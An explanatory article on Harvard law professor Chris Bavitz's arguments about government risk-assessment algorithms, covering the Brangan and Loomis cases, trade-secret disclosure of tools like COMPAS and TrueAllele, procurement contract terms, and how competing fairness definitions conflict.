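# Chris Bavitz on government use of algorithms: due process, procurement and public oversight

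## Who is Chris Bavitz, and what has he argued about government algorithms?

Christopher Bavitz is a clinical professor at Harvard Law School and managing director of its Cyberlaw Clinic, where law students work for real clients on technology matters. Between 2017 and 2019 he argued, mostly with co-authors, about under what conditions governments should adopt automated decision systems, software that makes decisions about people or gives officials a score or recommendation to use in making them. His main example is the growing number of American judges who consult a computed estimate of a defendant's risk when they decide on bail, sentencing or parole.

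According to his Harvard Law School faculty profile, *Christopher Bavitz*, he litigated copyright and trademark cases from 1998 to 2002 and later served as senior director of legal affairs at EMI Music North America, before joining the clinic in 2008. His practice still centers on intellectual property and media law. That background is relevant to the courts because vendors, the private companies that sell or license tools to government, may refuse to show how their tools work by claiming a trade secret. A trade secret is business information that the law protects because it is valuable and kept confidential.

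Most of his work on government software came out of Algorithms and Justice, a project of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. The clinic began at the center, and he is now a faculty co-director there. The center ran the project as part of a wider initiative on the ethics and governance of AI with the MIT Media Lab. The project always covered more than the courts, and its page, Berkman Klein Center's *Algorithms and Justice*, lists decisions about who qualifies for public services, where to send health inspectors and police, and how to draw voting districts.

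### Risk scores in a bail hearing

A risk assessment tool estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. Its developers use statistics to find which facts about past defendants were associated with a missed hearing or a new offense, and the tool uses the same facts to score a new defendant. Officials sort the scores under labels such as low, medium and high, and the judge considers the result along with everything else in the case. Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues (2017), in *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature*, pointed out that the sorting is "a matter of policy, not math". If a tool puts the chance of a missed court date at one in five, somebody still has to decide whether that is "high", and a judge who sees only the label may not realize that anyone made that choice.

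Due process is the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before government takes away liberty or property, including a chance to answer the evidence. It matters a great deal at the bail stage because the law still presumes the defendant innocent, and time in jail can damage a family and lead to the loss of a job. But a released defendant may fail to return to court or put a victim at risk.

Before the joint work, Bavitz wrote about this tension on his own in a blog post of September 5, 2017, *MA SJC Ruling on Bail Instructive Re* (Bavitz, 2017). The post discusses *Brangan v. Commonwealth*, a Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decision that did not involve software. Jahmal Brangan had been in jail since January 2014, following his arrest for armed robbery. His bail ranged from $20,000 to $50,000 in cash, which he could not pay. His only trial had ended in a mistrial because the prosecution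 acted improperly.

The court ordered a new bail decision. It held that judges may set bail beyond a defendant's means, but must give reasons when the likely result is long detention. They must confirm that they considered the defendant's finances, explain how they calculated the amount, and state why no less restrictive condition would bring the defendant back to court. The judge had not explained why Brangan's own proposal, $5,000 in cash and a GPS tracking bracelet, would not be enough.

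The ruling also separated two risks that the prosecution had conflated. Under the state's bail statute, a judge setting the amount of bail may consider the risk that the defendant will flee but not the danger the defendant poses to others, which may count only toward other conditions of release. For Bavitz, this meant that a judge using software must know which question the tool helps to answer, what data it uses, and at what stage of the legal analysis its output may count. A single score that combined flight risk with danger would be a poor guide to the amount of bail, because the statute excludes danger from that decision.

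Two months later, Barabas and colleagues described this problem in existing tools, writing that most pretrial tools did not adequately distinguish the risks they were said to predict. They contrasted a defendant likely to miss court because of mental illness with one likely to commit a violent crime while awaiting trial. A report could label both "high risk", though a court would want different conditions of release for each.

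*Brangan* also shows that a risk score leaves out much of a bail decision. The court expected the judge to compare alternatives, such as a smaller sum with a bracelet against a larger sum without one. An estimate of one defendant's risk does not include this comparison unless the tool's designers built it to do so. Bavitz concluded that designers must understand the legal decision in detail, and that complying with a state statute is not enough if the result violates due process or equal protection, the constitutional guarantee against unjustified unequal treatment by the state. He did not rule out a role for software in bail decisions.

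### The record from 2017 to 2019

On October 10, 2017, Bavitz moderated a panel on AI and justice at the center. Berkman Klein Center (2017) listed the possible harm these systems could do to autonomy, dignity and due process among the questions for discussion. But *Algorithmic fairness* (2017), a liveblog of the event, paraphrases one panelist, Christopher Griffin, as asking what the alternative was, given that human decision-making has its own problems.

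The open letter followed on November 9. Eleven faculty members and researchers from Harvard and MIT signed it in their individual capacities, including the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Ronald Rivest, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain and the Media Lab's director, Joichi Ito. They wrote because the Massachusetts Senate had just passed a bill that would have required a pretrial risk assessment tool, and they asked for such tools to be studied before any became mandatory. Bavitz helped draft the letter, but its positions are those of all eleven signatories.

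He discussed the letter with Gretchen Weber on November 29 in a 33-minute episode of the center's podcast, Radio Berkman. According to the episode description, Metacast's *When a Bot is the Judge* (2017), he spoke about the need for more transparency and scrutiny in the adoption of these tools, which were by then spreading through court systems from Arizona to New Jersey. He also gave a talk of just under thirteen minutes, *Algorithms and Justice*, for Harvard Business School's Digital Initiative in about 2017 or 2018.

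In July 2018 the project published a retrospective on its first year, the Berkman Klein Center's *Algorithms and Justice*, under its own name rather than any individual's. It also documents other joint work from the period. Bavitz was one of ten authors, led by Finale Doshi-Velez and Mason Kortz, of a November 2017 paper on explanation. The paper dealt with the problem that a person may be legally owed reasons for a decision, while a system that weighs thousands of factors may be unable to give reasons a human can follow. In May 2018 he and four co-authors prepared a briefing book on AI for state attorneys general. Researchers from Harvard and MIT also sent Massachusetts legislators a second letter that spring, and the law that finally passed called for a year of study by a commission instead of immediate adoption.

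The longest piece of work, *Assessing the Assessments*, came out on December 14, 2018. Bavitz wrote it with Sam Bookman, Jonathan Eubank, Kira Hessekiel and Vivek Krishnamurthy for state and local officials. They examined four states that had adopted risk assessment tools early or tried to: Kentucky, Wisconsin, California and Pennsylvania. From the four histories, they drew a set of questions for buyers.

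Bavitz returned to the Massachusetts legislature on October 1, 2019, to testify for bills that would create a commission on automated decision systems across state government. Thirteen colleagues joined his written submission, again as individuals, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Establishing a Commission in MA re* (2019). Elizabeth Strassner, a student at the clinic, reported on the hearing in *MA Legislature Considers Proposals to Study Use of Algorithms in Government* (2019), quoting Bavitz as calling the proposals "an important — indeed, necessary — step" toward securing citizens' due process and related rights.

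That testimony is his latest dated statement on the subject. Among the recent publications on his Harvard Law School profile, nothing on government algorithms is newer than the December 2018 report. He has since spoken about AI in other settings. In April 2024 he gave a "Last Lecture" to the graduating class, and Harvard Law Today's *With an AI assist, Bavitz urges students to look beyond the binary* describes a talk on generative AI and its legal, creative and professional uses. Berkman Klein Center (2024) quotes him as saying that the issue was not whether humans or machines do things better but "what better means". The remark could apply to bail, but he made it about a different technology, so it is weak evidence of what he now thinks about courts.

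### Four stages, and the law at each

The 2018 retrospective contains the model that connects these pieces. The project team observed that a tool typically reaches the public in four stages, each of which tends to raise its own kind of legal question.

| Stage | What happens | Legal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A developer, often a private company, builds a tool for a particular need | Contracting: dealings between officials and private developers |
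| Procurement | A government office chooses the tool and buys or licenses it | Contracting: the terms of the deal and the fairness of the buying process |
| Deployment | Officials use the tool in their work | Due process: how much an affected person may learn about the decision and contest |
| Impact | The tool's use affects the population, or part of it | Equal protection: whether constitutionally protected groups fare worse |

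The model is useful mainly for showing how its rows are connected. Berkman Klein Center researchers found that agreements signed before a tool goes into use determine many of the later opportunities to revise or improve it. A purchasing decision can therefore cause problems for a defendant years later. Eric Loomis, for example, challenged his sentence in Wisconsin on due process grounds because he could not examine how COMPAS, a privately owned risk assessment tool, worked. A contract might have dealt with that secrecy in advance.

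Procurement is also a chance for a government to decide what it wants. While collecting information on tools for a public database, the team traced some of the main causes for concern to poorly defined goals, unclear ideas of success and vague plans for measuring it. Greater accuracy does not solve this problem, because a court system that has not decided whether it wants fewer people in jail, fewer missed hearings or fewer new offenses cannot tell whether its tool is working.

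The team acknowledged as a limitation that its scheme takes existing government functions largely as given and proposes modest safeguards around them. Computer scientists kept asking the project's lawyers what a system should optimize for, which in criminal justice raised the question of what punishment is for. Five of the open letter's signatories (Barabas, Karthik Dinakar, Ito, Madars Virza and Zittrain) pursued that question in a separate paper, which Bavitz did not co-write. They argued that the debate over risk assessment was fundamentally about purpose and not only about bias or accuracy. The letter's signatories agreed on how a state should adopt a tool, but not necessarily on what the tool should be for.

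### Acceptance on conditions

In November 2017 Barabas and colleagues accepted that risk assessment tools "may have a place in the criminal justice system" and might, by some measures, improve on the status quo. In doing so, they addressed a point Griffin had raised a month earlier. If judges working unaided are inconsistent or biased, refusing a tool also has drawbacks, and the sensible comparison is between the tool and present practice.

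Even so, the signatories wanted design and implementation to rest on research and data, follow clear policy goals, and meet standards of transparency, fairness and rigorous evaluation. They called decisions about confinement and punishment "non-delegable" and ruled out any technological aid that the state could not inspect, audit and improve, which would exclude even a tool that predicts well.

The meaning of "non-delegable" is the least settled part of the position. On its face, the term allows a score to inform a judge but not to replace one. But the signatories warned that judges, prosecutors and defendants may give a number too much weight because a computer produced it. If a judge followed the score in nearly every case, the judge would still be the legal decision-maker, but the score would determine most outcomes. The signatories proposed training, record-keeping and a consistent framework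 for interpreting scores, all of which depend on how people behave once the tool is in use.

The 2018 report has a more practical focus. Bavitz and colleagues wrote it for officials already considering a purchase, and their published summary takes no position on whether courts can legitimately base decisions on predictions of a defendant's conduct. Officials who disagree on that question can therefore still use the advice, but it includes little of the argument against actuarial prediction itself.

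The Berkman Klein Center retrospective describes criminal justice as a case study and names the assessment of Medicaid benefits and the evaluation of teachers as places to apply the lessons next. The reasoning is probably that an agency buying software to assess benefits goes through the same four stages as a court system, and that due process protects some interests in property as well as liberty. Bail suits a case study because the stakes are plain and *Brangan* had spelled out what a judge must explain. It is less certain how far the lessons apply elsewhere, because a bail hearing has a judge, an adversary and a duty to give reasons, and an agency's routine decision may have none of these when it takes effect. By October 2019 Bavitz was supporting the wider application in his testimony on the House bill, which covered "automated decision systems that may affect human welfare" and was not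 restricted to the courts.

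## What does due process require when a vendor claims a trade secret?

A defendant cannot answer evidence without knowing what it is. When a judge consults a score from a privately owned tool, the defendant may see the score and the facts that went into it, while the vendor refuses to reveal how the tool calculated it. Wisconsin's highest court ruled in 2016 that a judge may consider such a score at sentencing. Bavitz and his co-authors wanted more disclosure than that ruling required.

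### How COMPAS reached sentencing

Judges and court officials, rather than legislators, brought risk assessment into Wisconsin's sentencing hearings. Bavitz and colleagues trace the practice to a 2006 pilot program, Assess, Inform, Measure, which aimed to identify low-risk offenders and steer them toward lighter sentences. Each of the eight participating counties chose its own tool. La Crosse County chose COMPAS, which the company Northpointe had designed to help corrections agencies manage offenders. In 2009 the legislature required risk assessment, but only for assigning community services after conviction. The state's corrections department later adopted COMPAS, in 2010 according to Bavitz and colleagues and in 2012 according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

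Prosecutors in La Crosse County accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any role in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The plea agreement allowed the judge to consider the dismissed charges. The judge also received a presentence report, a background document on the defendant, with a COMPAS assessment attached. The assessment's three bars, each on a scale of one to ten, showed a high risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending.

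The presentence report cautioned that risk scores should not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor cited the scores as factors in the sentence anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record under supervision), and the risk assessment. The judge sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five years of supervision after release.

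### Why the court rejected Loomis's claim

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing on three due process grounds. He argued that the secrecy of COMPAS kept him from checking whether the information used to sentence him was accurate. He also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence, and that the tool improperly took gender into account.

Loomis based his secrecy argument on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which a judge imposed a death sentence based partly on information the defendant's lawyers never saw. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin found the comparison imperfect because Loomis and the judge had the same copy of the assessment. The assessment listed 21 questions and answers, including his 12 earlier arrests, and he could have corrected any wrong answers. He could also have used other facts to argue that the scores were inaccurate.

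That reply is much stronger for the inputs than for the calculation. Loomis could check his number of arrests, but he could not learn how much it raised his score or whether the tool weighed it sensibly. His expert witness, David Thompson, had testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The court acknowledged that Wisconsin had not yet completed a validation study on its own population.

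On the claim to an individualized sentence, the court reasoned that a score would raise due process problems if it decided the outcome, but here it was one factor among several. The sentencing judge had said afterward he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the court concluded that he gave it "little or no weight". The gender claim failed because the court thought including gender made the predictions more accurate, and because Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender. He had not brought an equal protection claim.

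The court then restricted how judges may use the tool. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor on whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment must warn the judge of five things:

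- The vendor has invoked its proprietary rights to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- Scores use group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, Wisconsin has not completed its own validation study, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
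- The developer intended COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and did not develop it for sentencing.

A judge who reads a warning of this kind learns that information is missing but does not receive it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined the majority opinion, wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and received few answers. They had also denied Northpointe's request to file a brief, over her dissent. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. She would have required sentencing judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

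Bavitz and colleagues asked why Wisconsin had used such a tool so widely for ten years before anyone put formal safeguards in place, setting aside whether the court decided the case correctly. The ten years run from the first county pilots. Loomis's presentence report shows that the corrections department had issued its own caution before the ruling, but the prosecutor still used the scores to argue about the sentence. Bavitz and colleagues concluded that a state that sets no rules at the outset may leave appeal courts to write them case by case.

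### What the defendant and the judge need to know

Bavitz and colleagues gave three reasons why defendants should know their score and the factors behind it. Someone may have entered incorrect information because of a clerical mistake, a misspoken answer in an interview or an error in a police record. The tool may be unreliable, and a defendant should be able to challenge it. A tool that is reliable in general may also be wrong about one person. In their example, an algorithm rates a defendant as more likely to miss court because of past substance abuse, and the defendant can show that the problem is over.

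Loomis had a good opportunity to correct his inputs but little opportunity to test the tool. He could have offered evidence that COMPAS misjudged him, but he would have had to guess which facts mattered most to the score. Bavitz and colleagues conceded that most defendants may lack the means to challenge a tool's reliability. They still valued such challenges as a source of accountability, probably because a flaw that one defendant exposes may affect everyone the tool has scored.

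Judges also need to know whether a score measures flight or danger, and whether it covers any new offense or only violent ones. They need to know the period it covers, because a five-year estimate is less useful at a bail hearing, where only the time before trial may matter. They should also know whether the score includes problems that treatment can change, because a defendant's progress may have made it out of date. As the 2017 open letter pointed out, officials choose where "high risk" begins, so judges need to know that threshold.

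### The argument against secret tools

In that letter, Barabas and colleagues expected vendors to resist scrutiny for business reasons. They told legislators to balance those "private pecuniary interests" against the "overwhelming public interest" in a criminal justice system that satisfies due process. Their rule against tools that the state cannot inspect, audit and improve would probably have excluded COMPAS, since even Wisconsin's highest court could not find out how it calculated a score.

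The rule concerns what the state can see, and a state could audit a tool in confidence without defendants learning how it works. The signatories therefore also supported broader disclosure. They welcomed an amendment to the Massachusetts Senate bill that would have made a tool's risk factors, underlying data, validation process and bias audits public records, which defendants could obtain in litigation. As an example of a further measure, they cited a New York City proposal to require agencies to publish their source code and let people run their own data through the algorithm.

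The letter and the Wisconsin ruling conflict less directly than they appear to, because the court was deciding the minimum that the Constitution requires, while the signatories were advising a legislature, which may demand more before it lets courts use a product. The letter is weaker on the method of disclosure, because the signatories did not explain why due process would require opening a tool to the public if a confidential examination by the defense would be enough.

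Bavitz and colleagues argued that fair outcomes require transparency, but that even an open process, a transparent tool and public data could still produce unjust results. They wanted transparency to extend beyond the code and the company behind it to the agencies that choose and use a tool and the data its use generates. In Kentucky, for example, a racial gap in pretrial release widened because judges in different counties responded differently to the same tool, which nobody could have found by reading the code. Bavitz and colleagues also recognized that the privacy of the people in a dataset may limit its release.

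### Explaining a decision without opening the software

A defendant may be able to get reasons for a score without seeing the program. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), which Bavitz co-wrote, defines an explanation as a description, in terms people can understand, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. The explanation should show how far a given input influenced or determined the result.

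"Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation" found that society generally demands an explanation when a decision affects someone else, there is value in knowing whether it was wrong, and there is reason to suspect an error. American law applies these conditions unevenly. A judge must explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can detect and challenge mistakes, but can often rule on a request for a hearing with little or no explanation. Nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness. A government agency must publicly justify a new policy, though courts usually defer to its individual decisions unless they are arbitrary. The paper recommended holding AI systems, for the present, to the standard of explanation that the law applies to people.

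An examiner can test a system without seeing its code by changing one input at a time and comparing the results. If a loan system gives a different answer when only the applicant's race changes, race affected the decision. Similarly, rerunning the assessment of the defendant with a history of substance abuse, but without that history, would show whether it accounted for the "high" rating.

The paper also describes a more formal version, in which the system turns a set of inputs, x, into a prediction, ŷ. A separate explanation program applies a readable rule to the same inputs to produce its own prediction, ỹ. The explanation is faithful if the two predictions still agree after small changes to x, and regulators can measure how often they do.

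Doshi-Velez and colleagues concluded that explanation is distinct from transparency and need not expose a trade secret. To make explanation possible, designers must decide in advance which human concepts it will use, and the system must store its inputs so that someone can rerun the decision later. Human explanations can be unreliable too, because people are often inaccurate about their reasons after the fact. That matters for *Loomis*, in which the court relied on the sentencing judge's later statement that the score had made no difference.

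The paper is in tension with the 2018 report, in which Bavitz and colleagues insisted that nobody can validate a tool's variables for bias "unless the algorithm is publicly known". That is too strong as a general claim. Changing one input at a time can reveal some kinds of bias, and the news organization ProPublica compared COMPAS's error rates for Black and white defendants even though the vendor kept its method secret. The two positions are easier to reconcile if they concern different tasks. A defendant disputing one score mainly needs to know what determined it, but an official choosing a tool for thousands of cases has reason to examine its design. Bavitz had different co-authors on each work, so the tension does not show that he changed his mind.

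### Partial disclosure and protective orders

One compromise would let the vendor keep the algorithm secret but require it to release the training data and performance figures. This would have answered Thompson's question about who was in the comparison group, and would help an expert judge the tool's overall reliability. Loomis, however, still would not have known why he scored high. As Doshi-Velez and colleagues noted, statistics about a system's performance cannot be used to assign blame or innocence for a particular decision. A defendant would also need an explanation of the individual score.

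A court can also issue a protective order, which lets the defense examine confidential material on condition that it keeps the contents secret. Villasenor and Foggo (2020) argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Due Process, and Criminal Sentencing* that vendors should not be able to use trade secret law to block access to a risk assessment's algorithm and data. They argued that protective orders could provide that access while preserving the vendor's rights. They also wanted courts to preserve a snapshot of the algorithm and its inputs for each assessment, since a later version might give a different score.

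In 2016 a federal judge ordered access to the source code of New York City's software for interpreting DNA found at crime scenes. According to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021), examination of the code revealed a serious flaw that tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Some vendors allow access without an order. PR Newswire's *DC Court Rules STRmix Source Code Inspection Is Available, But Unnecessary* (2019) describes a company that kept its code proprietary but opened it to defense experts on request.

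Cybergenetics, the maker of a rival program called TrueAllele, resisted. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2021), which Bavitz directs, reported that a New Jersey defendant named Pickett sought the program's source code under a protective order and lost in the trial court. An appeals court sided with him in February 2021. The Associated Press (2021) quoted the court's reasoning that code is "a human-made set of instructions that may contain bugs, glitches and defects". It also reported testimony that shows how demanding such a review can be. The company's cofounder had said that the program ran to about 170,000 lines and that a few dozen could take a person hours to decipher. Criminal Legal News adds that the company first tried to confine the defense expert to a device at the prosecutor's office, where he could take notes but not make copies.

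The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit was less receptive in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, decided on March 26, 2026. The defendant wanted the source code of TrueAllele, the DNA analysis program that had linked him to a gun. The court held that the government could establish the program's reliability without disclosing the code. The defense already had the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, and the chance to run the program on about 27,000 other DNA profiles. The government had also identified 42 validation studies.

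*Anderson* is weak support for the secrecy in *Loomis*. The *Anderson* judges distinguished an algorithm, the method a program follows, from source code, the text that carries it out, and Loomis had neither. Anderson's case also concerned trial evidence, which the government must show to be reliable before a jury may hear it. Because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing in Wisconsin, the state's Supreme Court declined to consider whether COMPAS would pass such a test. Other recent decisions favorable to DNA software have also been about admitting results. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro* (2025), the Superior Court of New Jersey refused to exclude findings from STRmix, and Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) lists nine appeals upholding TrueAllele's reliability. These rulings do not settle what a defendant may inspect when a judge uses a secret score at sentencing.

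Another drawback of protective orders is that they settle access one case at a time. ProPublica could publish New York's code only after the judge lifted the order covering it. In *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, Cybergenetics was at first unwilling to disclose TrueAllele's code, but the court later let defense experts review it under a protective order. One of those experts later testified for Anderson. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit noted that the expert had not tied any specific fault in the code to the defense's claims, and that Anderson had not asked for relief from the earlier order to present any. This is the best argument for the public disclosure that Bavitz and his co-authors wanted, because what one expert learns under seal may never reach the next defendant. In 2019, Bavitz and his co-signatories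 warned that secrecy could also obstruct a state commission.

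## How should a government decide whether to build or buy, and on what terms?

By the time a defendant asks a court for access to a tool, the government may already have promised the vendor secrecy in the contract. Before it buys a tool, the government therefore needs to decide what the tool is for, who may examine it and how to judge whether it works.

Officials who buy algorithmic tools often lack the background for it. Bavitz and colleagues observed that legislators usually decide to adopt risk assessment and then leave the choice of tool to the executive or judicial branch. Some states gave the job to an expert sentencing commission, but more often it went to generalists who contract for "everything from stationery to uniforms". Software is also harder to try before buying than those goods are. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities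 Govern AI*, found that cities had to sign contracts before they could use systems behind a vendor's paywall. Several employees regretted the terms once harms appeared, and one city discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

### Voting machines and the case for public development

A government can develop a tool itself, with its own staff or hired developers, or it can buy or license one that already exists. In their 2017 letter, Barabas and colleagues urged Massachusetts to fully explore developing its own tools before choosing to buy or license existing ones.

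The signatories based their warning on electronic voting, which local governments upgraded to after the disputed presidential election of 2000. Nearly twenty years later, many still had contracts they disliked with a handful of vendors, whose machines and tallying services were unreliable. Some vendors asserted intellectual property rights in ways that complicated audits of the machines' accuracy. Dissatisfied governments seldom switched, because they had already spent the money and would have had to rework procedures designed around the product. The signatories saw "strong arguments" for developing risk assessment tools publicly, sharing results across jurisdictions and letting the public question the outcomes, but they did not insist that the state build its own tools.

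The analogy to voting machines works well for lock-in, since a court system also trains its staff and writes its rules around one product, but it understates how hard a risk score is to audit. A vote count has a correct answer, which officials can check against paper ballots where these exist, whereas a risk score predicts conduct that the court's own decision affects, because a defendant in jail cannot skip a hearing. Checking such a score takes more data and more access than a recount does, so a vendor's secrecy does more harm.

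Public development can be slow, and many governments lack the staff for it. Pennsylvania's legislature ordered its sentencing commission to develop a tool in 2010, and local opposition was still delaying a vote on it in 2018. Five of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied could not develop AI internally. Sharing a public tool would spread the cost, but each jurisdiction would still have to check it locally. California's corrections department, cited by Bavitz and colleagues, concluded that COMPAS might predict accurately elsewhere but did not in California.

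### What the contract should say

For a state that does buy, the 2017 letter and the 2018 report together contain a fairly specific set of demands:

- The vendor discloses the tool's inputs and algorithm, along with measures of its accuracy and bias. Wisconsin had instead signed non-disclosure agreements.
- The state can change the tool, its design and the rules for its use after launch, because a first attempt will need revision.
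- Review continues throughout the contract, against clear criteria that the state has made public.
- Each update comes with a detailed account of what the risk categories now mean.
- The vendor provides continuing training and support.
- Officials choose among products on transparency, accountability and fairness, and never on cost or efficiency alone.

Coglianese and Lampmann, in *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability* (2021), proposed a narrower disclosure term that would require the vendor to show what goal the algorithm serves, that it works correctly toward that goal, and that officials are using it as intended. They argued that validation results are not trade secrets, and that a vendor can always show people their own data without revealing anything proprietary. The vendor would agree in advance to let a judge privately review any information that does qualify as a trade secret.

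They also pointed out that secrecy can hurt the buyer. Houston's school district used a private firm's algorithm to evaluate teachers, and the teachers' union sued on due process grounds. Because the firm claimed trade secret protection, the district could not use the information the teachers wanted in its defense, and the court let the case go to a jury. The narrower term would have helped Houston. It is a reasonable fallback for a government whose vendor will not publish its code, though it would not satisfy Bavitz and colleagues, who wanted the algorithm itself to be public.

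Federal purchasing rules now address some of the same issues. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (April 3, 2025), requires agencies to buy "effective and trustworthy AI capabilities in a timely and cost-effective manner". *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy, lists protection against lock-in and updated policies on intellectual property and data among the memorandum's requirements. Digital Government Hub's *Example Automation + AI Policies, Standards + Guidance* adds performance monitoring. These requirements closely match the signatories' concerns of 2017. But AGORA's summary includes the lowest cost to the taxpayer among the memorandum's aims, while the signatories worried that cost would crowd out other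 criteria.

Later federal rules moved closer to the disclosure that Bavitz and his co-authors sought. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* describes a memo requiring vendors to document their training process, their steps to reduce risk, and their scores on tests of accuracy and bias. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their policies. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported on October 1 that the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, had issued AI contract language ahead of formal rulemaking. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reported that the language would take effect on October 19 and included changes some industry groups had requested. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reported that some people who had commented on the draft were relieved but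 still worried about how the clause would work in practice. All these rules govern federal purchases, so a state court system still has to write its own terms.

### Four questions for a buyer

Even with good terms, an official still has to choose a tool. Bavitz and colleagues proposed that buyers ask about each tool's accuracy, fairness, interpretability and operability. They had considered borrowing the human rights impact assessment, a review that companies carry out before projects such as mines, but found two weaknesses. Human rights standards set a minimum, so a buyer cannot use them to choose between two tools that both meet it. A single assessment before purchase may also miss discrimination that emerges only as predictions accumulate.

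To check accuracy, a buyer should ask for independent validation studies rather than rely on the vendor's claims. The tool should predict at least as well as alternatives that don't use an algorithm, such as structured expert judgment. A 2016 ProPublica investigation in Florida suggested that COMPAS was only marginally better than a coin toss among defendants it had rated as higher risk, which Bavitz and colleagues called "simply not good enough".

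Vendors and researchers often report a tool's accuracy as the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the tool gave a randomly chosen defendant who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and ranking every pair correctly gives 1. Some of the most widely used tools score between 0.65 and 0.75, so they put such a pair in the wrong order between a quarter and about a third of the time.

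AUC measures how well a tool ranks defendants by risk, so an AUC of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of them receive the right label. It is the same wherever officials set the threshold for "high risk", and it does not measure whether errors fall more heavily on one group. Bavitz and colleagues wanted everyone in the justice system to know a tool's accuracy, so that judges would give a score some weight without treating it as definitive.

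Defendants need to be able to interpret a score in order to answer it. Interpretability also matters in practice to the buyer, because judges may need basic training in statistics to understand the scores. The authors thought that a tool could counter a judge's implicit bias only if the judge trusted it enough to set aside a first impression.

Operability means that staff can run the tool reliably. Some tools require answers to hundreds of questions, which creates more chances for error. Wording can also affect the results, since "are you using drugs at the moment?" may get a different answer from "do you use drugs?" A buyer should ask whether the questionnaire needs translation, how many agencies must supply data, and what happens when some data is missing. The budget has to cover administering the tool as well as licensing it.

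These aims can conflict. A tool that uses many changing facts from several agencies may predict better than one that uses a few fixed facts, but it will be harder to explain and run. Bavitz and colleagues left it to the buyer to weigh these aims. They insisted, though, that a tool's value depends on how well people use it, which favors simplicity when the gain in accuracy is small. They also cited a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid that found COMPAS no more accurate or fair than predictions by people with little or no criminal justice expertise. Buyers should therefore ask for evidence that a complicated tool predicts better.

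### Error rates and the choice of a fairness definition

The dispute over COMPAS shows why a government buying a tool needs to specify what it means by "fair". ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had classified 42% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants as likely to reoffend. Some scholars contested the analysis, and ProPublica acknowledged that the tool predicted reoffending correctly at the same rate for both groups. Bavitz and colleagues concluded that the two sides not only disagreed over method but also used different definitions of fairness.

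An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a tool flags people as high risk in two groups of 1,000.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| People the tool flags | 500 | 250 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 150 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate: wrong flags among people who do not reoffend | 200 of 500, or 40% | 100 of 700, or about 14% |
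| Share of reoffenders the tool misses | 200 of 500, or 40% | 150 of 300, or 50% |

A judge can trust a flag equally in either group. But among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are almost three times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The tool also misses a larger share of group B's reoffenders, and ProPublica reported the same pattern for white defendants.

The cause is arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, s the share of those reoffenders whom the tool flags, and v the share of flags that are correct. Correct flags make up p × s of the group, so wrong flags make up p × s × (1 − v)/v. Dividing by the people who do not reoffend, 1 − p, gives:

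False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

If two groups have different values of p, an imperfect tool with the same v and s for both must have different false positive rates. To lower group A's rate to group B's while keeping 60% of flags correct, officials would have to reduce the number of people flagged in group A from 500 to about 179. The tool would then miss about 393 of the 500 people in group A who reoffend.

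The numbers in the calculation can also be disputed, because courts record the reoffending that police detect, and Bavitz and colleagues noted that disparities in policing affect detection. Part of a recorded gap like that between 500 and 300 could therefore reflect where police look. Tools may also use proxy variables, which are inputs such as housing status that correlate with race or another protected characteristic. A buyer should make the developer explain why each proxy is necessary.

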